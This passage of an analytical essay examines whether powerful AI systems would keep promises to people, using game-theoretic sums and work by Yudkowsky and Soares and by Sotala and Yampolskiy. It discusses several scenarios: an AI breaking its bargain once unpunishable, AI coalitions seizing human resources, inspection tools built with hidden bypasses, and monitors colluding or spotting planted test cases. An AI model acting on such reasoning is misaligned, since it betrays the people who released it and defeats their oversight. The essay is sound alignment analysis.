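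Partners who can read the agent's code will also see that it will attack once its chance of success passes one half, so they have no reason to offer it a long agreement while it is weak. To get one, it has to change itself so that it would keep its word even if it were sure to get away with breaking it. In the example, taking everything would then be worth 100 and honest dealing 25, so the agent must count a breach as a loss of more than 75.

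Judged by its present goals, the AI will lose 75 from this change if it ever becomes that strong. Suppose the long agreement brings it 25 before then. It gains by changing only if it thinks its chance of becoming that strong is below one third. An AI that expects to dominate therefore has the least reason to bind itself, although its promise is the one people most need to rely on. It has a much better reason if people would otherwise shut it down, because it would then lose both the agreement and its future power by refusing.

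### A promise made while weak

Yudkowsky and Soares, in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, consider an AI that people could still shut down. People offer to let it grow into a superintelligence if it promises to devote a good part of the universe's resources to a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would break the promise, because nobody could punish it by then. Even if training gave it some preference for keeping deals, they expect that preference to develop into something strange that wouldn't benefit people.

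They accept that an unpunishable AI could still have a reason to keep its word. If people released only AI systems that would later keep the bargain, an AI would have to be of that kind to get released. The same reasoning applies to DUPOC, whose partner must be provably cooperative to gain anything. But a superintelligence looking back might conclude that people would have released any AI that made the right promises. In that case, its honesty played no part in its release, and it has nothing to gain by being honest now.

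The less people ask for in return for releasing an AI, the less accurately they need to judge whether it would keep the bargain. Suppose they always release an AI that would keep it, and mistakenly release one that would break it with probability *b*. A promise-keeper ends up with a share *s* of the resources. A promise-breaker gets everything if people release it and nothing otherwise, so its average share is *b*. Keeping the promise is the better policy when *s* is greater than *b*. If people ask for half of the resources, they have to catch more than half of the promise-breakers, but if they ask for a tenth, they need to catch only a little more than one in ten. However, an AI has this incentive to keep its promise only if it can settle before its release what it will do afterwards.

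Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could do even this well, because inspectors would have to predict how an AI will reason once it is far more intelligent. They think a weak AI trained to talk like an honourable person might promise sincerely, but they regard the superintelligence it grows into as a different person, who might not feel bound by that promise, just as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made when they were four.

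The AI could offer people tools for inspecting its thinking, but people couldn't tell whether the tools worked, because an AI capable of building strong safeguards could also leave itself a way around them. This objection is strong when only the AI understands the tool, but weaker when people can test the tool on models in which they have planted hidden motives, as in AuditBench. So far, though, such tests have mainly shown how much inspectors miss.

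There are historical examples on both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the East India Company, which helped Mir Jafar become ruler of Bengal and soon ruled Bengal itself in all but name. They concede that some European powers mostly kept their treaties with Native American tribes, and that many rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously after they no longer needed their help. They attribute this to human honour, which they don't expect an AI to share.

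### Several powerful systems

The argument depends on the assumption that one AI comes to dominate. If several have similar power, each still needs the others, and none can take much from another without a serious risk of destruction. Under the formula for *T*, an agent with an even chance of winning and 100 to lose gains nothing on average by attacking. AI systems of equal power can then still benefit from being open with each other long after they have stopped benefiting from being open with people. Reciprocity works best between parties that can hurt each other about equally. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that AI systems which cooperated with each other might still decide to exploit humans together, and they cite experiments in which people who felt powerful cared less about the weak.

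The members of such a group might hesitate for their own sakes. Suppose a country's younger citizens agreed to kill everyone over 80 and share out the property, promising one another that this would happen only once. They would have little reason to believe the promise, especially those who were already 75. Everyone may be safer if the group leaves property rights alone. AI systems that had robbed people could similarly fear that some AI systems would be robbed next.

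Suppose ten AI systems each hold resources worth 100, and people hold another 100 between them. If the AI systems seize and divide what people have, each gains 10. If the precedent raises each one's chance of later losing everything by *h*, it expects to lose 100*h*, so the seizure is worthwhile only when *h* is below one tenth. If people held only 10, each AI would gain 1, and the seizure would be worthwhile only when *h* was below one hundredth. People would then be safer with a small share of the world's wealth. This fits the hope of the economist Robin Hanson, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss, for a legal framework that both sides have an interest in upholding, so that AI systems would leave people their savings as the young leave the retired theirs. But people also need the Earth to stay habitable, and AI systems might find other conditions more useful, so they could have more to gain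 than people's property.

Transparency among the AI systems would weaken this protection. If the ten could rewrite themselves so that none would ever turn on another, and could prove it, *h* would fall to zero and robbing outsiders would benefit them however little the outsiders had. The proof would have to be very good, because even one member with an undetectable way to cheat would keep the others nervous.

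Reputation protects people in a similar way, and transparency could remove that protection too. If AI systems judge each other by past conduct, one that betrayed people would look like a bad partner. But if they can read its code, they may see that it cheats only those who can't, like a used-car seller who is honest with mechanics, and still trust it.

### Whether people would be left out

People would therefore be in the worst position if powerful AI systems could read each other and people could read none of them. One drastic response would be to build AI systems that are as hard as possible for anyone to interpret, including other AI systems. These systems would find it harder to form coalitions against people. They might even help to prevent anyone from building readable systems, whose ability to trust each other would make them dangerous rivals. But people would give up their best chance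 of finding out what the unreadable systems want, and the plan would fail if a capable enough AI learned to read them anyway.

People also have trouble making themselves believed, and in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma one unreadable player is enough to prevent stable cooperation. People can still offer deposits, sign contracts, act through governments that debate in public, and keep their promises. In 2024, some users found that ChatGPT gave more thorough answers if they promised it $2,000, which they had no intention of paying. Yudkowsky and Soares object to this on moral grounds, although they don't expect a superintelligence to reciprocate. There is also a practical objection, because an AI that knows people have broken such promises has less reason to accept the next one.

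People might instead use AI systems that they already trust to read the others. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly conclude that once AI systems hold great power, people and simple programs couldn't enforce laws against them, so somebody would first have to create AI systems that reliably respect human values. Doing that would already solve much of the original problem.

A system that only had to read code and report truthfully might be easier to build. People could test such systems by giving the same code to several from rival developers, including some known exploiters, and checking which systems reported them. But the systems might pass the test by recognising the planted cases, or collude with each other and with the system they were examining.

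At present people train AI systems and own the machines they run on, so *T* is small and people can refuse to deploy a system they can't read well enough. They could also require systems to be readable to people, as well as to other AI systems, before giving them more power. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI don't impose any such condition yet, and they answer to no authority that could. A condition imposed now would protect people later only if the systems kept themselves readable through every later rewrite, including those they made after they no longer needed anyone's permission.
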